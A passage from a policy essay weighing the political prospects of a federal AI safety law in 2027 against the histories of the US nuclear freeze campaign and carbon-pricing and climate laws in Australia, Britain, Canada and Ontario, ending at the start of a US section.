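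Democrats could try to avoid the 60-vote requirement by changing the Senate's rules, which takes a simple majority, or by using the special procedure for budget bills. That procedure is meant for taxes and spending, so a duty to test AI models would probably not qualify. Trump could veto a bill passed either way, so the 60-vote rule is the main obstacle only for a bill he is willing to sign.

A veto override is possible, but it would require about a quarter of Senate Republicans and at least one in six House Republicans to defy Trump. By early December, five House Republicans had signed on to one of the bipartisan safety bills or to a new AI safety caucus: Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin, Maloy and Nathaniel Moran. Even if all five voted to override, Democrats would still need at least 24 more Republicans.

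The 99-to-1 Senate vote of 2025 is weak evidence that the votes exist for federal rules on AI companies. Republican senators showed that they would reject a White House position on AI, but they did so to leave the states alone. A senator who dislikes federal interference in state law may also dislike federal rules for companies.

Forecasts differ mainly over whether Trump's opposition would stop a strong bill. Hashim expected a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027, because election defeat would embolden Republicans to oppose Trump and might persuade him to sign. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) treats the threat of a veto as a chance for light regulation. The seat totals favor Londono's view unless Trump changes his position or a serious incident changes many Republicans' minds. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment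 bank Raymond James, thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

### A new committee and the defense bill

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants the Senate and House to create a joint committee on AI safety. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that it would be modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946. Such a committee could hire specialists and keep them working on AI after public attention moved elsewhere.

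A joint committee would be difficult to create because other committees already control the subject. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to both its commerce and science committees, and Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the science committee, has her own plans for AI regulation. A joint committee with power over bills would take some of that work from the existing chairs, while one without that power might only hold hearings. The atomic energy committee, a precedent for the idea, had unusual power over legislation, but critics thought it had grown too close to the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

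Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defense bill. Trump would then have to accept them or veto the whole bill. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a legal protection for internet companies, and Congress overrode the veto within days. Republicans who would not defy Trump over AI alone might do so to fund the military. But the White House can use the same method, and in 2025 it tried to use a defense bill for preemption.

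Limits on chip exports fit more naturally into the defense bill than safety tests do. In 2025, the Senate's version of the bill would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but negotiators dropped the requirement. In early December 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers had taken its chips to China, according to a headline summary beside the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026).

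The Commerce Department already enforces chip controls, which could reduce catastrophic risk indirectly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that slowing China's progress would give democracies room to slow their own. But the controls don't require American companies to use that time for safety. Without a separate safety law, companies could keep building more powerful models just as quickly, even with a larger lead over China.

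### What a deal might cost

Preemption is still the most obvious thing Democrats could offer Trump in exchange for a safety law. It is also becoming more valuable to AI companies, because every new state law gives them another reason to accept a single federal one. New York's law is about to take effect, Illinois requires yearly independent audits, and California lawmakers have proposed going further. Democrats may therefore get better terms if they wait, but an accident could happen first, or the public could lose interest.

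A deal in 2027 would also leave the Trump administration to carry out a law it had not wanted. State attorneys general could punish companies that broke their safety plans, but if the Commerce Department wrote weak minimum requirements for those plans, the states could not add stronger ones.

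## The nuclear freeze campaign, 1980 to 1987

American voters have taken a position on a catastrophic risk before. In the fall of 1982, ten states held referendums on a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop building up their nuclear arsenals. Nine approved it. President Ronald Reagan campaigned against the freeze and won 49 states in the 1984 election. In 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, and historians still argue about how much the freeze campaign contributed to it.

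### A demand people could explain to a neighbor

In 1979, several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. That December, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Randall Forsberg told the groups that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. Forsberg was a defense researcher who had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm.

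Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes its central demand, a "mutual freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons". The freeze also covered missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver those weapons. Without tests, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could easily develop new warheads, and the bans on production and deployment would stop them from making more weapons or putting finished ones into service. Each side would be able to verify the other's compliance, and the rough balance between them would hold while they negotiated reductions.

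President Lyndon Johnson had suggested a nuclear freeze in the 1960s, and Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, proposed one in 1979. Anyone could describe the freeze in a sentence, whereas most arms control proposals consisted of technical limits that few people could follow. A local organizer interviewed for WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* remembered thinking, "This is something I could talk to my neighbor about." People who distrusted the Soviet Union could also support the freeze, because it would apply to the Soviet Union too.

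Reagan's policies made a nuclear freeze seem urgent. After taking office in January 1981, he began a large arms buildup, and some of his officials talked openly about fighting and winning a limited nuclear war. Doctors' and scientists' groups were already warning the public about the effects of such a war, which gave the campaign credible allies with members of their own. Wittner writes that by mid-1982 the campaign was active in three-quarters of congressional districts. Its leaders worked hard to look mainstream. They put the national office in St. Louis instead of an East Coast city, and they planned to enter electoral politics only after winning over interest groups and the wider public.

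Local activists put the freeze on the November 1980 ballot in western Massachusetts, where it won in 59 of 62 towns. Maar reports that it won in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried the same day.

### Broad support, low priority

On June 12, 1982, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York against the arms race, in what was then the largest political rally in American history. That fall, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the national electorate. Wisconsin approved it in September, and eight of the other nine states did so in November. It lost only in Arizona and in three of the local votes.

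The closest of these victories that Maar describes was in California, where the freeze won 52% to 48%. Supporters spent about $2 million on advertising there, while the White House worked against the freeze nationwide. On the same day, Californians elected Pete Wilson, a Republican who opposed the freeze, to the US Senate over Governor Jerry Brown, who supported it. Voters could endorse the freeze in the referendum without giving up anything else they wanted, but in the Senate race they had to weigh it against taxes, jobs and their opinion of the two men.

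Support in national polls was even higher. In five polls from 1983, an average of 72% favored a freeze and 20% opposed it, almost the same as the year before. Some of this support was shallow. In a *Newsweek* poll from March 1982, 60% favored a freeze, although 43% had not heard of the campaign for one.

Few people considered nuclear war the country's main problem. Gallup's results, collected in *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*, show that only 3% named the fear of war or international tensions in mid-October 1982, about two weeks before the November referendums. Unemployment was then very high, and 61% named it. Mentions of war rose as the economy recovered, as Wlezien's work on the "most important problem" question would suggest. They stood at 14% in October 1983 and 11% in February 1984, and passed unemployment only in January 1985, after the presidential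 election, when they jumped to 27%.

Many supporters of the freeze also disliked the Soviet Union, which would have to agree to it. NORC surveys found that the share of Americans who disliked Russia peaked at 45% in 1982, the year of the referendums, and fell to 27.5% by 1986. *Public mood* (Yankelovich and Doble, 1984) found that Americans thought their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear war, yet held contradictory views of the Soviets. It was consistent for a voter to want both countries to stop building nuclear weapons and to want a tough president to handle the talks.

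Reagan used this distrust, saying in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the freeze campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviets directed it, and an FBI report released the following March confirmed this. A poll reported by Time after the November votes found that only 32% saw the campaign as a genuine grassroots movement, down from 38% in June. Reagan's attacks may have damaged the campaign's reputation, but they did little to reduce support for the freeze itself.

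### A freeze resolution that allowed new missiles

In March 1982, Hatfield and Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a resolution calling for an immediate freeze. Reagan backed a rival resolution that the White House had helped draft. That resolution also used the word "freeze", but Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* explains that it would not have restrained new weapons until both countries had agreed to reduce their arsenals to equal levels. James Cicconi, a White House aide, argued that the administration had to adopt "freeze language" to co-opt a significant part of the movement.

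The Federation of American Scientists predicted that spring that legislators who opposed the freeze might suffer at the polls, as opponents of the anti-abortion movement had. House members seem to have been divided on how seriously to take this prediction. In August the House voted, by a margin of two, to replace a freeze resolution with a general call for arms reductions.

Democrats gained 26 House seats in November 1982, during a severe recession, and tried again in 1983 to pass a freeze resolution. Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution* reports that the House debated the new resolution for 42 hours. Much of the debate was about whether it would bind the president, which it would not. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that opponents then won an amendment under which the freeze would lapse if the United States and the Soviet Union failed to achieve arms reductions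 within a period set by their negotiators. Reagan welcomed the amendment the day after the resolution passed, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983).

The final text also left the United States free to modernize and deploy nuclear weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983). Even then, each country could replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type. The resolution was a symbolic policy, since it bound no one and asked for less than voters had approved in 1982.

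Twenty days later, the House approved money for the MX, a new long-range missile that could carry ten warheads. The Senate did the same the next day.

| Date | Vote | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1982 | House replaced the freeze with a call for reductions | 204–202 | Voteview |
| May 1983 | House added the time limit to the new freeze resolution | 221–203 | NZPA-Reuter |
| May 4, 1983 | House passed the amended resolution | 278–149 | Voteview |
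| May 24, 1983 | House approved money for the MX | 239–186 | Voteview |
| May 25, 1983 | Senate approved money for the MX | 59–39 | Voteview |
| October 31, 1983 | Senate set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment | 58–40 | Voteview |

The House has 435 members, so at least 82 must have voted for both the freeze and the MX (278 + 239 − 435). If 27 of those 82 had voted against the missile, the House would have rejected its funding.

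These members could argue that the freeze was mutual, so the United States had no duty to stop until the Soviet Union agreed. Some may also have believed that a new missile would give American negotiators something to trade. But the campaign had hoped that supporting a freeze would make legislators less willing to pay for new weapons, and for a large group it did not.

The vote totals also cast doubt on how much the 1982 election changed the House. In August 1982, 202 members voted against replacing the freeze. In May 1983, after the referendums and the Democratic gains, 203 voted against weakening it. The comparison is rough because the second amendment, unlike the first, kept the idea of a freeze. Still, much of the apparent growth in support from 202 votes to 278 came after the House had made the resolution easier to support.

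Later attempts to stop the MX came close. The House rejected one by 217 to 208 in November 1983 and another by 218 to 212 in May 1984, according to Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984). The second attempt would have succeeded if six Southern Democrats who had opposed the missile in November had not switched sides in May.

### Reagan against Mondale

Reagan gave voters who feared nuclear war other reasons to support him. In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to build a shield against nuclear missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him eight months earlier that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. The plan appealed to people who wanted protection from nuclear war without trusting the Soviets. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean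 airliner, which deepened distrust of Moscow.

In 1983, Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech to evangelicals, partly to argue against the freeze. By 1984, he was talking about compromise and imagining an American couple and a Soviet couple comparing notes about their children.

The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, former vice president Walter Mondale, endorsed it. Maar writes that Mondale failed to make arms control a defining issue of the election, but The Texas Observer (1986) describes him pressing it repeatedly until Reagan announced a meeting with the Soviets. In *The Second Presidential Debate of 1984* (1984), Mondale accused Reagan of learning only after three years in office that most Soviet missiles were based on land. This was an attack on Reagan's competence, and announcing a meeting gave Reagan a way to answer it.

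Reagan won 58% to 41% among voters interviewed for the American National Election Studies' *Overview of the 1984 National Election Studies*. When researchers asked people to name one or more of the most important problems facing the country, 16% named disarmament and 12% named nuclear war, compared with 36% for government spending and the budget and 29% for unemployment. War and peace mattered to many more people than the 11% in Gallup's February poll suggests, but those who named the subject did not necessarily support the freeze. Some who named disarmament may have thought that Reagan's buildup was the best way to achieve it.

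The study found that 52% of Reagan's voters wanted the United States to get tougher with Russia, about twice the share among Mondale's voters. Only 23% of Reagan's voters wanted more cooperation. Among the independents and Democrats who voted for him, 49% wanted a tougher policy and 26% wanted more cooperation. Mondale would have had trouble winning over these voters with a promise of arms control, even if most of them had told a pollster they favored a mutual freeze.

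The economy had recovered and voters saw Reagan as the stronger leader, so his 1984 landslide was not a referendum on the freeze. But the freeze campaign had set up a political organization, Freeze Voter '84, to defeat him, and politicians could see that he had opposed the freeze and still won.

In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the political scientist David Meyer attributes the campaign's decline partly to its success with politicians. They adopted its language, diluted its demand and moved the argument into Congress, where activists had less control over it. The issue lost much of its urgency once Reagan was also talking about arms reductions. Maar similarly calls the campaign a "victim of its own successes", because its rapid growth had brought in allies who could say they supported a freeze and then vote for the MX missile a few weeks later. News coverage declined after 1983, and in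 1987 the campaign merged with an older disarmament group.

### Whether the campaign changed Reagan's policy

The White House took the campaign seriously. William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote in an April 1982 memo that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another aide, Red Cavaney, warned that it was likely to dominate public debate "at the expense of virtually everything other than jobs". Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, told Wittner that officials had seen it as a possible threat in the 1984 election.

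But most of the documents Maar cites are about publicity, and recommend speeches, newspaper articles and visits to states with referendums. One unsigned letter proposed using abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, who were considering a statement against the arms race. The documents are strong evidence that the campaign affected what officials said in public, but much weaker evidence that it changed what they were willing to accept from Moscow.

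Wittner, a historian, and Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, believe the freeze campaign affected policy. Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that protest has helped push American presidents toward arms control. It quotes David Gergen, Reagan's White House communications director, as saying that officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program".

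The timing gives their argument some support. Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution in March 1982. On April 17, Reagan said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." In May he presented a proposal for talks on long-range weapons. The Congressional Research Service (1982) observed that his delay in presenting a proposal had left a void for the freeze's supporters to fill. But he had announced plans for such talks the previous fall, so the campaign may have hastened them rather than caused them.

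Wittner's best evidence comes from the memoirs of George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state. Shultz recalled Reagan saying in the fall of 1983 that if "arms control remains an issue", perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan was connecting a possible change of policy with public pressure. But Shultz published the remark ten years later, and Reagan never made Andropov that offer.

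The 1987 treaty grew out of a dispute over intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had deployed new SS-20 missiles, and NATO planned to respond with American cruise and Pershing II missiles. In November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviets scrapped their missiles, a proposal called the "zero option".

That same evening, Richard Burt of the State Department told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the administration had got the idea for the zero option from protesters' banners, according to the History News Network. Burt was partly joking, but the same article quotes an official who called the zero option "key to dealing with that popular, street-level criticism". Protest therefore probably influenced the offer that became the treaty. But the credit belongs mainly to the European movement, because the American campaign had not yet held its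 New York rally or won a statewide vote.

Maar notes that most observers at the time thought the zero option was meant to stall arms control. Under it, the Soviets would destroy missiles already in place, and the United States would cancel missiles it had not yet deployed. If those observers were right, Reagan made an offer for show that became binding after a later Soviet leader accepted its main terms.

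**The case for the buildup.** Griffith (2025), in a review of the historian Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, argues that the book exaggerates grassroots activists' influence on arms control. Freeman contends that activists sped up Reagan's approach to the Soviets and influenced the decision of Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader from March 1985, to seek a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Griffith replies that the administration rejected the freeze's goals and kept to the zero option throughout. It also stationed hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe, then traded them for the Soviet ones. On this account, a freeze would have prevented the deployment of the missiles that made the agreement possible.

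This argument is strong on the treaty's terms, since a freeze in 1982 would have left the SS-20s in place, at least until the two countries negotiated reductions. It is less convincing on why the Soviets agreed. They walked out of the talks when the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, and they accepted a deal only under a new leader. Abrams (2001), reviewing *Unarmed Forces*, goes further and calls the idea that Reagan's hard line was vital to the Soviet collapse "conservative mythology".

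The timing of the treaty fits Gorbachev's arrival better than it fits the freeze campaign. Gorbachev took power four months after Mondale's defeat, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty less than three years later. By then the campaign had faded and Reagan could not run again, so he had little personal reason to fear the voters who supported it.

Wittner answers that Western peace movements had influenced Gorbachev too. Gorbachev met their leaders often and told *The Washington Post* in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations, but he had an obvious diplomatic interest in pleasing Western peace groups. His decision to halt Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States is better evidence because he gave something up, although it also put pressure on Washington.

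**Reagan's own beliefs.** Some recent biographers argue that Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Maar objects that this leaves out domestic politics and overstates Reagan's part in making nuclear policy. Reagan's beliefs are also hard to separate from the public mood. In 1983 he saw an advance screening of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Nearly 100 million people watched the broadcast that November. Reagan could have sincerely wanted abolition before the freeze campaign began, and the campaign could still have made it easier for him to act on that belief.

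The campaign probably deserves most credit for the change in Reagan's language between 1982 and 1984, which began before Gorbachev took power and while the movement was at its strongest. It may also have made negotiations harder to avoid. Its influence on the final treaty was more indirect, since the terms came from an offer Reagan made before the campaign became a mass movement, and the breakthrough depended on a change of leader in Moscow.

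Records of what American negotiators were allowed to offer would be better evidence than speeches. If their instructions became more flexible soon after the New York rally or the referendums, before the Soviets made any concession, that would support Wittner and Knopf. If only the public statements changed, Griffith's account would look stronger.

### What was binding in the end

The 1982 referendums, the House resolution and the Democratic platform all left the law unchanged, and no president negotiated the comprehensive freeze that Forsberg had proposed. Part of the demand became law in 1992, when Congress temporarily halted American nuclear tests through a measure Hatfield had co-sponsored. The Soviet Union no longer existed by then, which made the law much easier to pass.

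The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, including those with conventional warheads, and banned them from building new ones. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases to check compliance. The treaty did not cover long-range missiles or weapons launched from aircraft or submarines.

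The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted for three decades, under presidents of both parties. The Senate had approved it in 1988, but President Trump withdrew the United States in August 2019 without another Senate vote. His administration accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. When Trump's plan to leave became public, The Nation argued that the peace movement in some respects "owns this agreement" and should defend it. Activists urged Congress to refuse to fund any weapon that would violate the treaty, but they no longer had the support of a mass movement. The treaty's end lifted its ban on building new missiles but did not restore the ones the two countries had destroyed.

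In June 2025, the Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* again demanded a "mutual and verifiable halt" to the development and deployment of more nuclear weapons, this time addressing the leaders of all the nuclear-armed states.

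## Climate policy after elections in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States

Climate campaigners got further than the nuclear freeze movement because they won binding national laws, but those laws proved harder to keep than to win. Australia's carbon price lasted two years, Canada's consumer carbon charge lasted six, and Congress cut the main American climate subsidies after less than three years. Britain's Climate Change Act has lasted 18 years, but the Conservatives, who helped bring it about, now promise to repeal it.

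### Australia's carbon price

A carbon price makes companies pay for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. Australia's Labor Party won the 2007 election promising to introduce one through an emissions trading scheme, in which companies trade a limited number of permits to emit. The Senate rejected the scheme twice in 2009. That December, Tony Abbott's colleagues elected him leader of the conservative opposition by one vote. He opposed the scheme.

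Before the 2010 election, the Labor prime minister, Julia Gillard, promised not to introduce a carbon tax. The election left her without a majority and dependent on the Greens and independents, some of whom wanted a carbon price. From July 2012, several hundred large emitters paid 23 Australian dollars a tonne, and households received tax cuts and higher benefits to cover the cost. The price was fixed until 2015, when trading was due to start. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 16 2013–14* notes that people called the scheme a "carbon tax" because of this fixed period, and the name made it look like what Gillard had ruled out.

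Abbott campaigned to "axe the tax". RenewEconomy's *Five years after carbon price repeal, Australia remains in policy abyss* describes warnings that lamb roasts would cost $100 and that the steel town of Whyalla would become a ghost town, and a promise that repeal would save people $550 a year. Abbott won the 2013 election, claimed a mandate, and got the repeal through Parliament in July 2014.

O'Gorman and Jotzo (2014) found that emissions in Australia's main electricity market were 8.2% lower in the two years when companies paid the carbon price than in the two years before. Electricity demand fell by 3.8% and emissions per unit of electricity fell by 4.6%, so cleaner power accounts for slightly more than half of the drop.

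The carbon price did not cause all of the fall in emissions. Australians had been using less electricity since 2010, largely because of better energy efficiency, according to The Conversation's *One year on from the carbon price experiment*. But The Conversation's *Did carbon emissions fall faster before the carbon price* reports that emissions from energy production fell by 6.5 million tonnes in the price's first year, compared with 3.5 million the year before.

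Australia's electricity emissions fell 9.7% over the two years and its total emissions fell 2.2%, according to official data in SBS's *Carbon emissions drop for second year*. Carbon Pulse's *CO2 emissions from Australia's electricity sector up 5.5% since carbon tax repeal* (2016) reports that electricity emissions rose 5.5% between the repeal and April 2016 as coal gained market share. If the two figures cover roughly the same power stations, the rise undid about half of the earlier fall in under two years.

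Abbott needed the votes of the Palmer United Party's senators for the repeal. The party refused to abolish the Climate Change Authority, which advises on targets, or a public bank that lends to clean energy projects, so Abbott could not remove them.

Labor returned to power in May 2022, when independents who campaigned on climate took several wealthy city seats from the conservative Liberal Party. Parliament then wrote into law targets of a 43% cut in emissions from 2005 levels by 2030 and net zero emissions by 2050. In 2023 it tightened the Safeguard Mechanism, which dates from Abbott's time in office and limits emissions from about 200 large industrial sites. The limits now generally fall by 4.9% a year until 2030, and a site that exceeds its limit must buy credits to cover the difference.

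Those credits put a price on carbon, but households don't see it on their bills. Labor had also built on a rule its opponents introduced, which made "axe the tax" harder to repeat. The new rules stayed in place after Labor won the 2025 election, but no other party has yet been in government to repeal them. In November 2025, both main conservative parties dropped their support for net zero by 2050.

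### How party competition produced Britain's Climate Change Act

In early 2005, two campaigners at the environmental group Friends of the Earth drafted a bill with legally binding limits on emissions. The Labour government did not want it. That December, David Cameron became leader of the Conservatives, who had lost three elections in a row, and used the environment to improve the party's image. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) describes how Cameron backed the campaign in September 2006, published a draft bill on green recycled paper, and pressed Prime Minister Tony Blair in Parliament for a yes-or-no answer.

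The environment secretary, David Miliband, said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea." Within six weeks of Cameron's announcement, Miliband had promised a bill. Carter and Jacobs (2014), in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, call this a "competitive consensus", in which the parties agreed on the direction of policy and competed to go further. The consensus also protected Labour, because the Conservatives could hardly attack a bill they had demanded.

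The government helped create some of the pressure on it to act. Carter and Jacobs found that Gordon Brown, then finance minister, had encouraged environmental groups to organize a mass campaign that would help the government justify stronger policies. Blair had encouraged business leaders to write him a public letter demanding action. In 2008, 465 members of Parliament voted for the bill, including 131 Conservatives, and only five Conservatives voted against it.

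The act requires the government to meet a target for 2050, originally an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels. A Conservative government raised the target to net zero in 2019. The government must also set interim limits, called "carbon budgets", 12 years ahead. Each budget limits the country's total emissions over five years. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the size of each budget and reports on progress every year. Ministers must respond but can reject its advice.

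The seventh budget allows 535 million tonnes from 2038 to 2042, about 87% below 1990 levels, according to a statement by the energy secretary, Ed Miliband (2026). That averages 107 million tonnes a year, but one cold winter or bad year need not break the law. If Britain emitted 120 million tonnes in the first year, it could still meet the budget by averaging just under 104 million in the other four.

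Courts can enforce the duty to plan. In 2022 the High Court ruled the government's plan for the sixth carbon budget unlawful because it lacked detail, and in 2024 it ruled the replacement unlawful too. But neither judges nor the committee can choose the policies, and the committee's influence is limited. *Advising national climate policy makers* reports that nearly half of the 700 recommendations the committee made from 2009 to 2020 were repeats. Experts interviewed for *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) disagreed about whether the act protected climate policy against backsliding.

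British governments have reversed many individual climate policies while leaving the Climate Change Act in place. *A hard Act to follow?* (Lockwood 2021) gives the example of onshore wind, which lost its subsidies in 2015 after opposition in Conservative areas. It attributes the act's survival partly to Britain's fairly weak high-carbon industries. Renewable energy subsidies worked well for the big electricity companies, which moved their investments away from fossil fuels and became strong supporters of climate policy. Conservative leaders also found the early carbon budgets easier to meet than they had feared.

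### The Conservatives turn against the act

In October 2025, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, although Lockwood had thought the consensus between the parties was unlikely to unravel. Theresa May, a former Conservative prime minister, called the promise a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded 'catastrophic mistake' by May*). Reform UK, a party to the Conservatives' right that was leading in the polls, had already promised to abandon net zero, so party competition was now pushing the Conservatives away from that consensus.

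The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the act raises energy bills, exposes projects to lawsuits and gives power to an unelected committee. The paper also objects that the act counts only emissions inside Britain. If a British chemical plant closes and Britain imports the same chemicals, Britain moves closer to its target, but global emissions may rise.

The complaint about imports is the most serious, though Lockwood attributes most of the fall in industrial emissions to better energy efficiency. The complaint about the committee is weaker, because Cameron wanted it to have more power than Labour gave it. Carbon Brief quotes an energy researcher who blames the recent rise in bills mainly on gas prices but accepts that climate policies have costs.

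Britain's parties have moved far apart on climate policy, as Parliament's latest votes show. On June 23, 2026, the House of Lords passed a motion regretting the seventh carbon budget by 61 to 60, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The motion did not block the budget, and the House of Commons approved it the next day by 329 to 93. All 85 Conservatives who voted opposed it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026).

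The Labour government has kept the targets, but in October, after war in the Middle East drove up energy prices, it announced that cheaper energy would now come first. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) reports that the government cut £1 billion from its program to insulate and modernize homes, and apparently up to £4.7 billion more, while calling itself "unshakably committed" to net zero. A government can therefore obey the act for years while cutting programs that later carbon budgets may depend on.

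The act stayed in force after changes of government in 2010 and 2024, but both times the incoming party supported it. No government has been elected on a promise to repeal it, and one that was would need only an ordinary majority in Parliament to do so.

### Canada's two carbon prices

Canada's Liberal government introduced two carbon prices in 2019. One was a charge consumers paid on fuels such as gasoline and natural gas, and the other applied to large industrial emitters. Provinces could run their own systems if these met federal standards.

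Canada's fuel charge began at C$20 a tonne and rose every year. At C$80 a tonne, in 2024, it added nearly 18 cents to the price of a liter of gasoline. The government returned about 90% of the money to households, and most received more in rebates than they paid directly. A household that paid $600 and received $800 would be $200 better off. It could gain more by driving less, because the rebate did not depend on how much fuel it used.

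Canada's carbon charge remained in place after the 2019 and 2021 elections. The Conservatives promised to abolish it in 2019 and proposed a smaller consumer carbon price of their own in 2021. The Liberals stayed in office both times, although the Conservatives won slightly more votes. Voters who wanted a carbon price had several other parties to choose from.

Inflation then made the charge much harder to defend. The new Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, adopted Abbott's slogan, "axe the tax". In 2023 the Liberals suspended the charge on home heating oil, which many people in the Atlantic provinces used. The exemption weakened the argument that rebates already protected households, and people in other regions asked why they still had to pay.

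Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025. ESG Today's *Carney Eliminates Canada's Consumer Carbon Tax* reports that his first act in office was to end the consumer carbon charge, which he had championed in the past. The charge had been due to rise to $95 a tonne that April and to $170 by 2030. Carney did not need Parliament because the law let the cabinet change the rates by regulation, and it set them all to zero (EY, 2025). Poilievre suggested that the Liberals would bring the charge back "two days after the election", according to MoneySense's *Why Canada is ending the consumer price on carbon*.

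The Liberals won that election in April, after trailing badly at the start of the year. Ending the charge took away Poilievre's best-known issue, since both main parties now opposed it. But the Liberals had also changed leaders, and Donald Trump's tariffs and threats to annex Canada dominated the campaign, so nobody can say how much the decision affected the vote. The Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price from Canadian law* (2025) sets out the new government's proposal, made in May, to remove the charge from the statute as well.

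The government kept the industrial price, which it described in *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025) as one of its most important policies for reducing emissions. Under the federal system, a company pays only for emissions above a standard for its industry. Suppose a factory emits 1 million tonnes and the standard for its output is 900,000. At $95 a tonne, it pays $9.5 million, or $9.50 for each tonne it emits. Cutting another tonne would save it the full $95, so it has a strong reason to reduce its emissions without having to pay for all of them. A factory that emits less than the standard earns credits it can sell.

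Most provinces, including Alberta, Ontario and Quebec, run their own industrial carbon-pricing systems. Consumers may pay some of the cost through higher prices, but gas stations don't display it.

### Wind turbines and votes in Ontario

A policy can also lose votes by placing its burdens on a few communities. Ontario's Liberal government passed the Green Energy Act in 2009 to replace coal power with renewable energy. The act guaranteed developers a good price for wind power and took away local governments' power to reject turbines. The premier, Dalton McGuinty, later said local vetoes would have kept the industry out. In a 2010 poll, 90% of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region.

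*Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2015) measured how wind turbines affected the Liberal vote in the 2011 provincial election. Communities could not refuse turbines, and developers mostly built where the wind was strongest. Wind speed has no obvious connection to politics, so the placement of turbines was close to random. Otherwise, comparing places with and without turbines could mislead, because developers might have chosen areas that were already turning against the Liberals.

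The study covered 6,186 precincts in the 26 districts where developers had proposed or built wind projects. By 2011, 184 precincts had a proposed turbine and 52 had a working one. Stokes first compared how the Liberal vote changed between elections in precincts with and without turbines. For example, if the Liberal vote fell from 45% to 30% in precincts with turbines and from 45% to 35% in those without, turbines would account for 5 points of the 15-point drop. This method assumes that, without turbines, support would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

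A second method used wind strength to predict which precincts would have turbines nearby, then compared the change in the Liberal vote in matched precincts. It gave a similar result without relying on the same assumption.

The provincial Liberals lost 4 to 10 percentage points in precincts with turbines, and the losses were larger where turbines were already running. Stokes detected an effect up to 3 kilometers away. Turnout rose by about 2 points near proposed turbines, but most of the loss came from people who switched their votes. The federal Liberal Party, which had nothing to do with the policy, lost only about a quarter as much support in the same areas, so most of these voters correctly blamed the provincial party.

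The Liberals lost about 6,050 votes in total because of turbines, roughly 0.14% of all votes in the province. Stokes notes that this may not have changed the result in any district. But the Liberals fell one seat short of a majority, the press blamed the turbines, and the government froze the wind policy in 2012.

The study shows that a small local opposition can punish a government for a policy that most people support. The backlash was strongest among people who lived near the projects, as it was in the later opposition to data centers. The study doesn't show that the Green Energy Act hurt the Liberals overall, because it couldn't measure how many votes the policy won in Toronto and other cities.

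### From permits to subsidies in the United States

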